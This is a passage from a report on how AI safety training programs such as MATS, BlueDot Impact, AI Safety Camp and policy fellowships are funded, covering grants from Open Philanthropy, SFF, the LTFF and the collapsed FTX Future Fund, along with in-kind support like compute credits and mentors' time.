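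LASR Labs, another London program, puts participants in small teams that each try to write a research paper. Two LTFF grants from 2022 may be part of its early history. LTFF gave Jessica Cooper $234,121 to try out a new London organization that aimed to increase the number of AI safety researchers tenfold, and gave Julia Karbing $60,000 for paid internships in which Oxford students worked on supervised projects. LASR Labs does not appear in either grant record, so counting these grants as its funding would be guesswork.

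The ERA fellowship in Cambridge developed from a summer fellowship at the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). In August 2022 the LTFF gave Hamza Tariq Chaudhry $2,500, partly for equipment for that summer fellowship. The grant went to an individual and is too small to show who paid for the program.

ML4Good runs intensive camps in machine learning and AI safety in several countries. In 2024, SFF recommended $48,000 for the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which works on policy and research. The receiving charity was EffiSciences, the French organization that started the ML4Good camps, but none of the money should count toward ML4Good.

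It is therefore not possible to give even a reliable total for LASR Labs, ERA or ML4Good. They may well have received large grants from Coefficient under a parent organization's name. The best place to look would be the accounts of LASR, ERA or their parent organizations.

SFF's 2026 round also supported the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which trains students around Harvard and MIT. It was due to receive $340,000 from Tallinn and $156,000 from Moskovitz, all guaranteed. The awards to it, AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS matter a great deal to the programs but make up about 2% of the money SFF recommended in the round. MATS, which had received SFF money in each of the three previous years, is not on the 2026 list.

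### Did the Long-Term Future Fund pay first?

The LTFF paid for many early attempts at programs. From January 2022 to April 2023 it gave about $890,000, or about 7% of everything it paid out in that period, to AI Safety Camp, PIBBSS, CHERI, Cooper's and Karbing's projects and a summer school in Prague. But no program with good records had the LTFF pay for its first attempt and Open Philanthropy take over the funding once it had proved itself.

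MATS comes closest, but even there Open Philanthropy paid first, in November 2021. Three months later, the LTFF made its first grant that seems to be for MATS, giving Oliver Zhang $3,600 to run a mentorship program with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The LTFF made its main MATS grant in June 2022, along with a $27,000 grant to pay Victor Warlop for having managed the first two cohorts.

The LTFF had supported MATS's original host before then, giving $60,000 to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative in April 2021. SFF recommended $347,000 that year for the initiative's work with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. This money helped build the organization that started MATS, but it wasn't given to fund MATS, which didn't exist yet.

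AI Safety Camp had been running for three years by 2021 and received LTFF money early in this record. SFF was supporting it by the end of that year and later became its main funder. PIBBSS also moved from the LTFF to SFF. Its first known LTFF grant paid for additional fellows beyond the number planned, so another funder had presumably agreed to pay for the original number.

CHERI is the program that the LTFF most likely helped to start. It received a small grant for a short summer program and then one about four times as large the next year. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy then took over its funding. ARENA, by contrast, received a large Open Philanthropy award but has no known earlier grant from the LTFF.

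Open Philanthropy also gave money to the LTFF, which further complicates the idea of a handover. If the fund mixed its donors' money, about $81,000 of PIBBSS's 2022 grant and $61,000 of CHERI's came from Open Philanthropy. The LTFF's managers chose these programs independently enough to reach people Open Philanthropy might have missed, but nearly half the money they granted came from Open Philanthropy. By 2023 the managers were trying to reduce that dependence, and Open Philanthropy was helping by giving two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

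The LTFF's clearest role was to pay for small additions and experiments, such as six more fellows at PIBBSS, a season of stipends at the camp, and trials like Cooper's. Some of those experiments may have become today's programs under new names. Others probably ended without leaving a trace in the databases, so a history based only on surviving programs would make the fund's choices look better than they were.

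### How far the small programs depend on one funder

In 2026, AI Safety Camp may depend on SFF's two donors almost as heavily as MATS depended on Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in 2025. The camp has one advantage over MATS, because its organizers have already run it without pay and on a budget of $58,000. But it nearly ended after losing one award and failing to impress one evaluator, which shows how easily a small program can be put at risk.

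PIBBSS could be much less dependent if it claims its pledges, because it must raise money elsewhere to claim them. ARENA and SPAR may be as dependent on Coefficient as MATS is, but without their budgets this is only a suspicion. The final table summarizes the known grants and the quality of the budget figures available for comparison.

| Program | Dates of known grants | Known grants by funder | Quality of the budget figure |
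|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 2021–2026 | SFF: $585,000, of which $138,000 is pledges; FTX Future Fund: $290,000; LTFF: $157,500 | Fair: two planned budgets for one edition |
| PIBBSS | 2022–2026 | SFF: $1,764,000, of which $1,476,000 is pledges; LTFF: $280,200 | Poor: only the cost of adding fellows in 2023 |
| ARENA | 2025 | Open Philanthropy: about $1.04 million | None |
| SPAR | Two-year award to Kairos | Coefficient Giving: an unknown part of $50 million | None for SPAR alone |
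| Apart Research | 2024 | SFF: $294,000 | None |
| Pivotal | 2021–2022 | LTFF: $168,596, if CHERI was its predecessor | None |
| LASR Labs | – | No grant that names it; possibly $294,121 from the LTFF | None |
| ERA | – | No grant to the program; $2,500 from the LTFF to one person | None |
| ML4Good | – | No grant that names it | None |

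## Who has paid for BlueDot Impact's courses and for AI policy fellowships?

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is BlueDot Impact's largest known funder. Its four awards from June 2022 to June 2025 total about $30.5 million. In September 2026, BlueDot's chief executive said the organization had raised $71 million, which would make Coefficient's share at least 43%. The donors of the other $40.5 million are harder to identify and may include Coefficient.

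Open Philanthropy also supported several organizations that run AI policy fellowships. Some are research institutes that do a lot of other work, so a large grant to one may include only a little money for fellows.

### BlueDot's awards from Open Philanthropy

BlueDot Impact grew out of two online courses, one on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can) and one on alternatives to animal protein. When it launched, BlueDot explained that the people who ran them wanted an organization that could focus on courses. Its early grants may therefore have paid for more than AI safety training.

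| Award date | Amount | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $2,009,000 | Unknown |
| June 2023 | $388,890 (£300,000) | Unknown |
| August 2024 | $2,468,511, originally $4,977,548 | Two years |
| June 2025 | $25,649,888 | Three years |
| Total | $30,516,289 | |

All four awards were for general support, but Good Ventures changed how it described BlueDot. *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* describes online courses that help people "increase the impact of their careers". By 2025, Good Ventures described BlueDot's mission as building the workforce needed to get safely through the arrival of transformative AI.

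A search by topic can miss these awards. Good Ventures lists the 2022 award under "Effective Altruism", and its *Grants Database* lists the 2025 award under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Neither is under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", where a reader would probably look first.

The 2024 award has two published amounts. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* lists £3,867,018, or about $4,977,548, over two years. Longterm Wiki's copy, *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, lists $2,468,511 and notes that the amount changed in February 2025. The new figure is 49.6% of the old one and would be exactly half at a slightly different exchange rate. Perhaps the funder cancelled the second year because it was already planning the much larger award that followed in June. If BlueDot received the original amount, Open Philanthropy's total rises to $33.0 million, or 47% of the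 $71 million.

### Who received the early money

Open Philanthropy made its first award, of $2,009,000, in 2022. *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)*, from Companies House, lists the company as incorporated on June 27, 2023, so another body must have received the money.

That body was probably Effective Ventures, two charities, one British and one American, that acted as fiscal sponsors for many effective altruist projects. The job site Escape the City lists BlueDot among those projects in its profile *Effective Ventures Foundation*. But the profile doesn't mention the grant, and the money for BlueDot could have gone to either charity.

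It is harder to tell who received the 2023 award because it came just as BlueDot was setting up its company. Good Ventures dates the award to June, while Open Philanthropy's next entry refers to its "July 2023 support". The new company existed for only the last four days of June. A payment in July could have gone directly to the company, but Effective Ventures might still have been handling BlueDot's money.

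BlueDot's first accounts run to June 30, 2024, so they can't show the 2022 money coming in. If Effective Ventures received it, the payment is in the accounts of that much larger charity.

### Open Philanthropy's share of BlueDot's income

BlueDot has given two figures for money raised that can serve as the total when calculating a share.

| Period | Money BlueDot said it raised | Known awards from Open Philanthropy | Share |
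|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $25 million | $25.6 million | About 99% or more |
| 2022 to September 2026 | $71 million | $30.5 million | At least 43% |

The 2025 figure comes from a job advertisement, BlueDot Impact's *Head of Operations*. Open Philanthropy's award alone was slightly more than $25 million, so BlueDot presumably rounded down. If the true total was below $26 million, all other donors together gave at most about $350,000. The advertisement may have appeared before the year ended, which would exclude any later gifts.

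This calculation counts the whole three-year award in 2025. Spreading the award evenly over the three years makes little difference, because BlueDot seems to have raised so little from anyone else. One year's share would be about $8.5 million, which is still at least 96% of the total when added to the other gifts.

The $71 million is much harder to explain. Manifund attributes the figure to a post by BlueDot's chief executive on September 12, 2026. Subtracting the four awards leaves $40.5 million, most of which BlueDot probably raised in 2026, since almost all of the 2025 total came from Open Philanthropy and BlueDot was very small before then. According to the job advertisement, it had recently grown from four people to eight.

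Coefficient is one likely source. It gave BlueDot a grant to support the career funding program that BlueDot took over on September 4, eight days before the chief executive's post. The four awards in the table don't include that grant, and Manifund gives no amount for it. A $10 million grant, for example, would raise Coefficient's share from 43% to 57%.

Judging from these records, Coefficient's share of the $71 million could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 100%, so the 43% figure isn't evidence that BlueDot has found other donors for most of its budget. The amount "raised" may also include pledges that BlueDot won't receive for another year or two.

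According to the job advertisement, BlueDot had trained more than 6,000 people in AI safety and biosecurity since 2022. Open Philanthropy's awards before June 2025 come to about $800 per person, or $1,500 with six months of the 2025 award added. The higher figure is about a thirtieth of what Open Philanthropy gave per MATS participant. These are rough estimates of what the courses cost, because other donors may have contributed and the money also paid for work other than teaching.

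BlueDot is now spending on a larger scale than it did in 2023, when it was a small online organization. According to Manifund, it grew from 6 to 20 people in six months of 2026 and expects to have about 50 within another year. It is also building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. A funding share based on 2023 would therefore be a poor guide to how BlueDot pays its costs today.

### How BlueDot became a grantmaker

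BlueDot's first grants were mostly to help people finish course projects. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 grants totaling just over $50,000, an average of about $650 each. Most went to course participants and facilitators, often to pay for computing power or access to AI models. These grants resemble the compute budgets that fellowships provide, so it is reasonable to count them as a training cost.

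BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000 and began paying for events and other projects. The limit is now $20,000, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, and people in the BlueDot community are still more likely to receive a grant. In May 2026, BlueDot added Career Transition Grants of up to $200,000 for people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. The table shows Manifund's count for November 1, 2026.

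| Program | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | 1,181 | $3,498,551 | about $3,000 |
| Career Transition Grants | 95 | $5,651,415 | about $59,500 |
| Both | 1,276 | $9,149,966 | about $7,200 |

The 95 career grants make up 7% of the grants but 62% of the money. Both programs cover biosecurity as well as AI, so not all of the $9.15 million is AI safety funding. That figure also excludes Seed Grants, which give new projects and organizations $20,000 to $200,000, because BlueDot doesn't publish a total for them.

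These totals count awards and can go down. Later in November, BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* listed 84 grants worth $5.3 million, 11 fewer grants than Manifund had counted. Some recipients may have withdrawn, or BlueDot may have moved their grants to another program. Recipients who find a full-time job also have to return unspent money. Rapid Grants kept growing, to 1,362 grants worth $4.3 million.

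BlueDot's public list of recipients is incomplete. When Manifund checked, the list included 851 Rapid Grants worth $2.09 million but left out 28% of the grants and 40% of the money. Anyone using it to trace donors' money through BlueDot to the final recipients would lose track of much of that money.

### Taking over Coefficient's career funding

Coefficient handed its program over to BlueDot in stages. According to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, BlueDot began helping to assess applications in May 2026, but Coefficient still made the final decisions. Grants from those months are therefore Coefficient's own. Since September 4, Coefficient has sent new applicants to BlueDot's two programs.

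The change also made it harder to get funding for a degree. Coefficient's program welcomed applicants seeking a master's or a doctorate, and two of the four past recipients on its page used their grants for that: Alexandra Souly for a master's in machine learning at University College London and Cecil Abungu for a doctorate at Cambridge. BlueDot generally doesn't pay for either degree because it thinks they are rarely the most direct way into the work. It makes exceptions, but applicants now have to argue for them.

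Coefficient accepted applicants from any country, but BlueDot can't send money to some countries, including China and India. This could exclude many people with the right skills. Coefficient may still support some of them in other ways, but the program they would once have applied to has closed.

### How one dollar appears in two lists

Suppose Coefficient gives BlueDot $500,000 for career grants, and BlueDot gives ten people $50,000 each. Coefficient's database would show one grant of $500,000, and BlueDot's list would show ten grants totaling $500,000. Someone who added the two lists together would count $1 million, twice what donors gave and twice what the ten people received.

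Donors gave between $25.6 million and $34.8 million in total. The lower figure is Open Philanthropy's 2025 award alone, and is correct if that award funded all of the $9.15 million BlueDot made in grants. Any grants funded from other money would add to the total, up to the higher figure. The exact amount is unknown because BlueDot hasn't divided its general support between courses and grants.

Before the handover, Coefficient paid career changers directly, so each dollar could appear only in Coefficient's records. The same support now appears twice, as a grant to BlueDot and as a grant from BlueDot. A chart that adds up every funder's list could therefore show career funding rising in late 2026 even if career changers received no more money than before.

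BlueDot offers to introduce Seed Grant recipients to Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy. If Coefficient later funds one of those people or projects itself, that grant is new money and belongs in the total.

BlueDot both runs courses and makes grants, which also makes it difficult to say who pays for the courses. By November 1, 2026, it had awarded more in grants than one year's portion of the 2025 award, assuming an even split across years, and it also had to pay for its courses, staff and new campus. BlueDot must have used other money, drawn on savings or spent the award faster than an even split would allow. If Coefficient's separate grant covered most of the career funding, the general support could have gone almost entirely to courses. Coefficient's share of the course budget is unknown without accounts that divide spending by activity.

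### Policy fellowships at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

AI policy fellowships prepare people for work in government or at think tanks, usually through research with a mentor or a placement in an office.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs fellowships of about three months, does its own research, advises officials and companies, and organizes workshops. *Grants Database* lists a general support award to GovAI in June 2025 but doesn't show how much of it went to fellows.

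Older grants for GovAI may be listed under its former host's name. GovAI was part of Effective Ventures' British charity until November 15, 2024, according to Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*. That charity used to be called the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is also the name of its movement-building project. An old grant to the "Centre for Effective Altruism" could therefore be for that project or for another of the charity's projects, such as GovAI, and only the grant's title or description can show which.

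The host's total income doesn't show the size of GovAI's budget. It fell from £140.6 million in the year to June 2022 to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025, partly because projects were leaving to become independent. A £1 million grant for GovAI would have been 0.7% of the first total and 8% of the second, even if nothing at GovAI had changed.

The charity's spending would be no better, because the £37.5 million for its last reported year includes the costs of the Centre for Effective Altruism and part of a year's costs for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. It also includes an £8.6 million loss in the value of Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that the charity had bought for events.

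Effective Ventures' income figures can also omit some transfers, because it housed EA Funds, and therefore the LTFF. If the LTFF made a grant to GovAI or BlueDot while both the fund and the grantee were in the British charity, the money would have moved between projects within the same legal body. The grant could appear in the LTFF's database without adding to the charity's income.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has a larger known award. Open Philanthropy recommended $11,510,081 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. This award is no easier to divide between the institute's fellowship and its think tank work on AI standards, the control of computing power and international agreements.

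An even split would give IAPS about $5.8 million a year. Thirty fellows a year, at the $40,800 that MATS quoted for an additional place, would cost $1.2 million, or about a fifth of that. The number of fellows is hypothetical, and a policy fellow who needs little computing power may cost less, but the example shows that it would be misleading to describe the whole $11.5 million as fellowship funding.

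Separating the fellowship's budget also has a drawback. Fellows at a think tank can learn from its researchers and use its offices and contacts, which the think tank would pay for anyway. A budget with only stipends and travel would understate both the fellowship's cost and its dependence on its host. If IAPS lost its general support, its fellowship could struggle even if another donor paid every stipend.

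### Training for Good and Talos

Training for Good created a fellowship for people who wanted to work on technology policy in the European Union. Talos, a separate organization based in Brussels, later took it over. Open Philanthropy's $461,069 award went to Training for Good, so it isn't part of Talos's income and doesn't count toward Talos's share in any year. Adding it to later grants for Talos would be reasonable when calculating the total the fellowship has received over its life.

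Training for Good also ran a fellowship for journalists, so the recipient's name and the amount are not enough to determine how much of the $461,069 went to policy training. The grant is 4% the size of the IAPS award, but a small organization can depend heavily on that much money.

### The dispute over Horizon

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The fellowship is Horizon's main work, so a general support grant to Horizon is much closer to fellowship funding than one to GovAI or IAPS. Open Philanthropy's share of the income on Horizon's tax return would therefore be a fair estimate of how much of the fellowship it funds.

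In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for fellows who advised Congress and federal agencies on AI. Critics in the article argued that this gave a billionaire's foundation influence over new laws. They thought the fellows would draw attention away from harm that AI was already doing and toward speculative future disasters. Some also worried that the rules people in this network favored, such as licenses for advanced AI, would protect the leading companies from competition.

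Horizon answered that its fellowship didn't exist to promote particular policies. It said it didn't select applicants for their belief in long-term dangers from AI and that its fellows held a range of views.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Horizon answered the question of whether it tells fellows what to think, but a funder can have influence without anyone giving instructions. Paying for someone with an interest in AI risk to work in a busy congressional office may by itself get the subject more attention. But the funding doesn't prove that a fellow changed any law, and the office could ignore the fellow's advice. A better test of influence would be to compare what Horizon's fellows worked on and recommended with what other staff did in similar offices.

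## What did the FTX Future Fund pay for, and what happened when it collapsed?

The FTX Future Fund spent little on AI safety training. By late July 2022 it had announced $840,000 for three training programs, or 0.6% of the roughly $132 million it had awarded by June. The total is about $7.3 million, or 5.5%, if it includes three organizations that did some training and two programs for young people that were at most partly about AI safety. The collapse badly hurt AI Safety Camp, but the organizers of the largest of the three training programs had already replaced that program with a cheaper course.

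### The awards

*FTX grants*, a copy of the fund's public list, has 112 entries totaling $91.3 million. Every entry is dated July 27, 2022, the date of the copy, so the dates in the table below are the latest each award could have been made.

The fund chose its first 262 grants in three ways, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022). Regrantors made 168 of them, worth about $31 million. By June 2022 the fund had more than 100 regrantors, and its staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours. The open call produced 69 grants worth about $26 million. The other 25, worth about $73 million, were staff-led, meaning the fund's staff found the projects.

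| Recipient | Amount | Route | Awarded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars Program | $490,000 | Regrant | May 2022 |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Probably open call | July 2022 |
| Artificial Intelligence Summer Residency Program | $60,000 | Regrant | July 2022 |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | Probably open call | July 2022 |
| EffiSciences | $135,000 | Open call or staff-led | July 2022 |
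| Apart Research | $95,000 | Regrant | July 2022 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5,000,000 | Staff-led | June 2022 |
| Non-trivial Pursuits | $1,000,000 | Open call | June 2022 |
| Total | $7,270,000 | | |

The public grant list labels most regrants but doesn't separate open-call grants from staff-led ones. The grants to AI Safety Camp and AI Safety Support probably came through the open call, because by June the staff had made only one AI award of their own, worth about $5 million.

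Only the top three recipients clearly fit this report's definition of a training program. The next three did some training alongside other work. AI Safety Support, for example, offered coaching and events as well as research training, and EffiSciences also promoted work on biosecurity and climate change. The Atlas Fellowship gave high school students scholarships and a summer program, and Non-trivial helped students plan careers working on major world problems.

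| What counts as training | Awards | Total | Share of $132 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that train people for AI safety | 3 | $840,000 | 0.6% |
| Those, plus organizations that do some training | 6 | $1,270,000 | 1.0% |
| Those, plus Atlas and Non-trivial | 8 | $7,270,000 | 5.5% |

The true shares could be higher because the public list is incomplete. By June, the fund had made more than twice as many awards as the list contains. Regrants are the worst covered, with about 46 listed out of at least 168. Beckstead and colleagues mention more than 20 regrants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research and study, mostly in AI safety. None of these is on the list, where the smallest regrant is $25,000. They went to individuals and wouldn't count as a program's income, but they paid for much the same thing as a small summer fellowship.

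### What $490,000 bought at ML Safety Scholars

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran ML Safety Scholars in the summer of 2022, an online program that taught machine learning and AI safety, mostly to undergraduates. The award was for up to 100 students over nine weeks, which comes to $4,900 per student, or about $544 a week.

Most of the award was for stipends. Thomas Woodside, who managed the program, gives the full stipend as $4,500 in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. If 100 students had earned it, $40,000 would have been left for nine teaching assistants and all other costs. The award didn't have to cover Woodside's salary, because a Long-Term Future Fund grant supported him for the first half of the program and the Center employed him for the second.

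The program cost less than planned because many students dropped out. It admitted just over 100 of more than 450 applicants, and 63 graduated. Students who dropped out didn't receive the final stipend, and graduates who skipped the optional final project got $500 less. Full stipends for all 63 graduates would have totaled $283,500.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, an analysis based on the Center's own models, puts the budget at $330,000. This is a model input, not an audited figure, but it is plausible because it leaves $46,500 after full stipends for the graduates. The budget comes to about $5,200 for each of the 63 graduates, compared with $7,800 if the whole award is counted.

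Beckstead and colleagues describe the award in one place as "up to" $490,000, so the $160,000 difference between the award and the budget may be money the fund never owed. Another possibility is that the Center received the full award and had money left over.

Most graduates said they wouldn't have taken part without a stipend, although the survey excluded dropouts. The money also attracted a few people with no interest in the subject. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism and thought at least two had enrolled intending to copy all their work.

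### Which awards the fund paid

Readers have to use recipients' statements and court records to work out what the fund paid, because the resignation letter from the fund's staff didn't list the awards that would go unpaid.

Two of the three training programs received some money. Woodside thanks the regranting program for financial support in a retrospective but doesn't give an amount. AI Safety Camp's organizers set aside $255,000 in case they had to return it, which suggests that most of their $290,000 had arrived. It is unclear how much the other six recipients in the table got.

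Some organizations received far more than the list suggests. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2022, according to a court motion described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). That is 13 times the ML Safety Scholars award, and the July list has no entry under the Center's name. The staff-led AI award of about $5 million may have been part of this money, since it has no obvious match on the list either, unless the fund counted Atlas as AI. The Center did much more than run a summer course, so the $6.5 million is a poor measure of what it spent on training.

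The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, reports in *Funding from FTX* that it received $1.25 million in 2022 from the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent organization. That grant isn't on the July list.

An entry on this list is therefore much weaker evidence of income than one in Coefficient Giving's database, whose grants are almost always paid. An FTX award might never have arrived, or the recipient might have had to return it.

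### What the bankruptcy estate tried to recover

When a company goes bankrupt, the people managing its remaining assets, known as the estate, can try to recover some of the money it gave away and use it to repay creditors. These claims are called clawbacks, and a charity can face one even if it did nothing wrong.

FTX's new managers asked political and charitable recipients to return their donations by February 28, 2023. They reserved the right to sue for the money, with interest, if recipients didn't return it, according to Forkast.

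In October 2023 the estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety for information about its FTX money. The request was part of an investigation and did not itself demand repayment. The estate also filed a complaint against Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and had already spent its FTX money.

The largest known settlement with a charity close to the training programs was with Effective Ventures, which agreed to return about $26.8 million, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. The public list shows $13.94 million for Effective Ventures' best-known project, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is only about half of the settlement.

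Effective Ventures also hosted the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the time. A fellowship could therefore belong to a legal entity with a large FTX debt even if the fellowship had never received an FTX grant. Effective Ventures said in *EV updates* that it expected the settlements to end the matter for both its British and American charities.

Small recipients may have been less likely to be sued. A comment in the forum thread *Habryka's Quick takes* cites a passage in the settlement filing which said that, among the people and organizations that received FTX money indirectly, many of the smaller ones weren't worth the cost of suing. The same reasoning might have protected a program with a $60,000 grant, but its organizers couldn't have known that in early 2023.

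ARC decided to return its $1.25 million voluntarily because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC called this an easy decision, since it had spent little of the grant and other donors were willing to replace it. AI Safety Camp had no such donors, and setting its grant aside probably left it short of money for salaries.

### What happened to the programs

AI Safety Camp, whose organizers ran the next edition as volunteers, is the clearest case of a program that shrank after the collapse.

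ML Safety Scholars never ran again, but FTX's failure probably wasn't the main reason. In September 2022, two months before the collapse, the Center for AI Safety was recruiting for an eight-week replacement course, according to its announcement, *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*. The Center expected the new course to be more cost-effective. Its model also estimated that $1 million spent on stipends for undergraduates doing safety research would produce about 18 times as much useful research as the same amount spent on ML Safety Scholars. The model depends heavily on rough guesses, but it shows that the Center had reasons other than funding to replace the program.

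The replacement course paid far smaller stipends. *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, an advertisement for the course that ran from February to April 2023, offered $500. But the course required only about five hours a week, compared with 30 to 40 at ML Safety Scholars. Students therefore earned about $12.50 an hour, within or just below the $12.50 to $17 that the older program paid for its planned nine weeks. The Center offered $500 again that summer, so it kept teaching after FTX's money was gone.

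At least two of the other recipients later found different funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supported Apart Research in 2024, and AI Safety Support received Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS, starting the month FTX collapsed. The MATS grants were for that program, so they didn't directly replace FTX's general support. The summer residency lasted only six weeks and was probably over by the time FTX collapsed. It is unclear how Atlas and Non-trivial made up for any FTX money they lost.

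### Did training programs come to depend more on Open Philanthropy?

If the collapse made training programs more dependent on Open Philanthropy, its share of their funding should have risen from 2022 to 2023. The table compares known awards of at least $50,000 to MATS, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, PIBBSS, ML Safety Scholars and the summer residency.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $7,059,775 | $5,677,671 |
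| FTX Future Fund | $840,000 | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $568,700 | $100,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | $186,000 |
| Total | $8,468,475 | $5,963,671 |
| Open Philanthropy's share | 83% | 95% |

Open Philanthropy's share rose by 12 percentage points even though it awarded less money. It awarded less because its funding for BlueDot fell from $2.0 million in 2022 to $0.4 million in 2023. Its awards for MATS rose slightly, from $5.05 million to $5.29 million.

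Most of the rise in Open Philanthropy's share came from FTX's disappearance. Without the FTX awards, its 2022 share would already have been 93%, leaving a rise of only about three points. The 93% figure is also the right starting point if none of the $840,000 counts as real income.

The result also depends on which year the November 2022 awards are counted in. That month Open Philanthropy awarded $3.6 million for MATS's third cohort, which continued into 2023. Counting that money in 2023 would change Open Philanthropy's shares to 71% and 97%, and its awards would rise from $3.5 million to $9.3 million instead of falling. It would then look much more as if Open Philanthropy stepped in after the collapse.

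But Open Philanthropy was already increasing its funding for MATS before FTX failed. It gave MATS $195,000 in 2021 and about $1.5 million between April and October 2022. The entries for the November grants don't mention FTX, and the program was already growing, so Open Philanthropy might have made the same awards even if FTX had survived.

Missing grants could also change the result. SFF supported MATS in 2023, but the table leaves that award out because the amount is unknown. An award of about $850,000 would cancel the 12-point rise. The table may be missing grants to other programs in either year.

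FTX would look far more important under the broadest definition of training. Counting its awards to Atlas, Non-trivial and the three organizations that did some training would cut Open Philanthropy's 2022 share to 47%. A fair comparison would also count Open Philanthropy's grants to similar organizations, which that figure leaves out.

The table also can't show the grants FTX would have made later. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors to spend by the end of its trial in the fall. By mid-June, they had used about $31 million, and more than half of them hadn't made a grant. If just 1% of the remaining $69 million had gone to training, that would have been $690,000, nearly as much as the three programs' awards combined. Some of it might have gone to new programs that had no other way to start, and those losses wouldn't appear in any funder's records.

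## What support never appears in the grant databases?

Training programs receive a lot of help that isn't a grant, so the funders' databases don't list it. AI companies give free access to their models and let employees work as mentors, other organizations provide desks, and many participants work for little or no pay. At MATS, the most valuable of these is probably mentors' time, worth very roughly $0.4 million to $5 million a year. Counting it would lower Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' share of MATS's 2025 support from 96% to between 77% and 94%.

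### Compute credits

MATS publishes the compute credits it has received alongside its cash gifts.

| Date | Company | What it gave | Value estimated by MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Anthropic | Credits for using its models | $35,000 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini Academic Program Award | $100,000 |
| November 2025 | Thinking Machines | Research grants | None given |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex, its coding agent | $120,000 |

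The credits with a stated value were equal to 0.6% of MATS's cash gifts in 2024 and 0.5% in 2025. If the Thinking Machines grants were worth $120,000, the value of the largest credit in the table, the 2025 figure would rise only to 1.1%.

OpenAI's gift of credits is also small compared with the compute MATS offers. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a compute budget of $12,000, or $1.44 million for a cohort of 120, and OpenAI's gift was 8% of that total. For winter 2027, MATS offered technical fellows up to $16,000 a month, or about $48,000 over the 12 weeks. OpenAI's gift would cover two and a half fellows at the maximum rate.

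But these budgets are upper limits. MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said in January 2026 that fellows had to justify what they spent and that most used far less than $12,000. He was speaking on *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that MATS sponsors. If the average fellow used a quarter of the budget, OpenAI's gift would equal a third of the summer cohort's compute costs. In practice it would replace less than a third, because access to ChatGPT and Codex can't replace the processors that some projects rent. Kidd also said that "basically, no one has compute limitations" at MATS, so losing the credits would probably raise its costs a little without stopping much research.

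MATS's estimates are probably based on what customers pay, which is usually more than a credit costs the company. The price of using a model has to help cover research, staff and profit, while answering one more request takes only some electricity and processor time. Unused credits cost the company almost nothing. If a company spends 40 cents to provide each dollar's worth of access, and fellows use half of a $100,000 credit, the gift costs the company $20,000. Credits can cost more when a company has more customers than it can serve, because a free request may then take the place of a paid one.

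A credit can also be worth less to the program than its list price, because it works only with one company's products and the program might not have bought that much access with its own money.

Other programs may receive credits without disclosing them. SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026* offers each research project up to $30,000 for expenses such as compute, but it's unclear whether grants to Kairos, SPAR's parent organization, cover all of that or companies provide some of it.

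### Mentors' time

MATS doesn't publish a count of its mentors by employer, but its pages give enough information to estimate a minimum. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, organized into "streams" that each follow a research agenda. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* names 13 mentors for one stream, 11 from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind led their own streams that summer. So at least 15 of the 100 mentors probably worked for companies that build advanced AI. The true number is likely higher, since Kidd named three other DeepMind mentors and said there were many more. Anthropic's involvement also seems stable, because a newer page, MATS's *Anthropic*, lists the same 11 employees.

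Fellows can expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, fellows reported that mentors spent a median of two hours a week, and an average of three, communicating with each fellow (*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*). Mentors also spend time on people who never become fellows. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda describes an online training phase for about 32 candidates, from whom he chooses about eight.

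It isn't clear who pays for mentors' time. MATS explains its fellows' stipends in detail but doesn't mention pay for mentors. Anthropic runs the session where researchers propose projects to the fellows in its stream, so its employees probably do at least some of their mentoring during paid working hours. In 2025, SPAR told prospective mentors that it did not pay them or their mentees.

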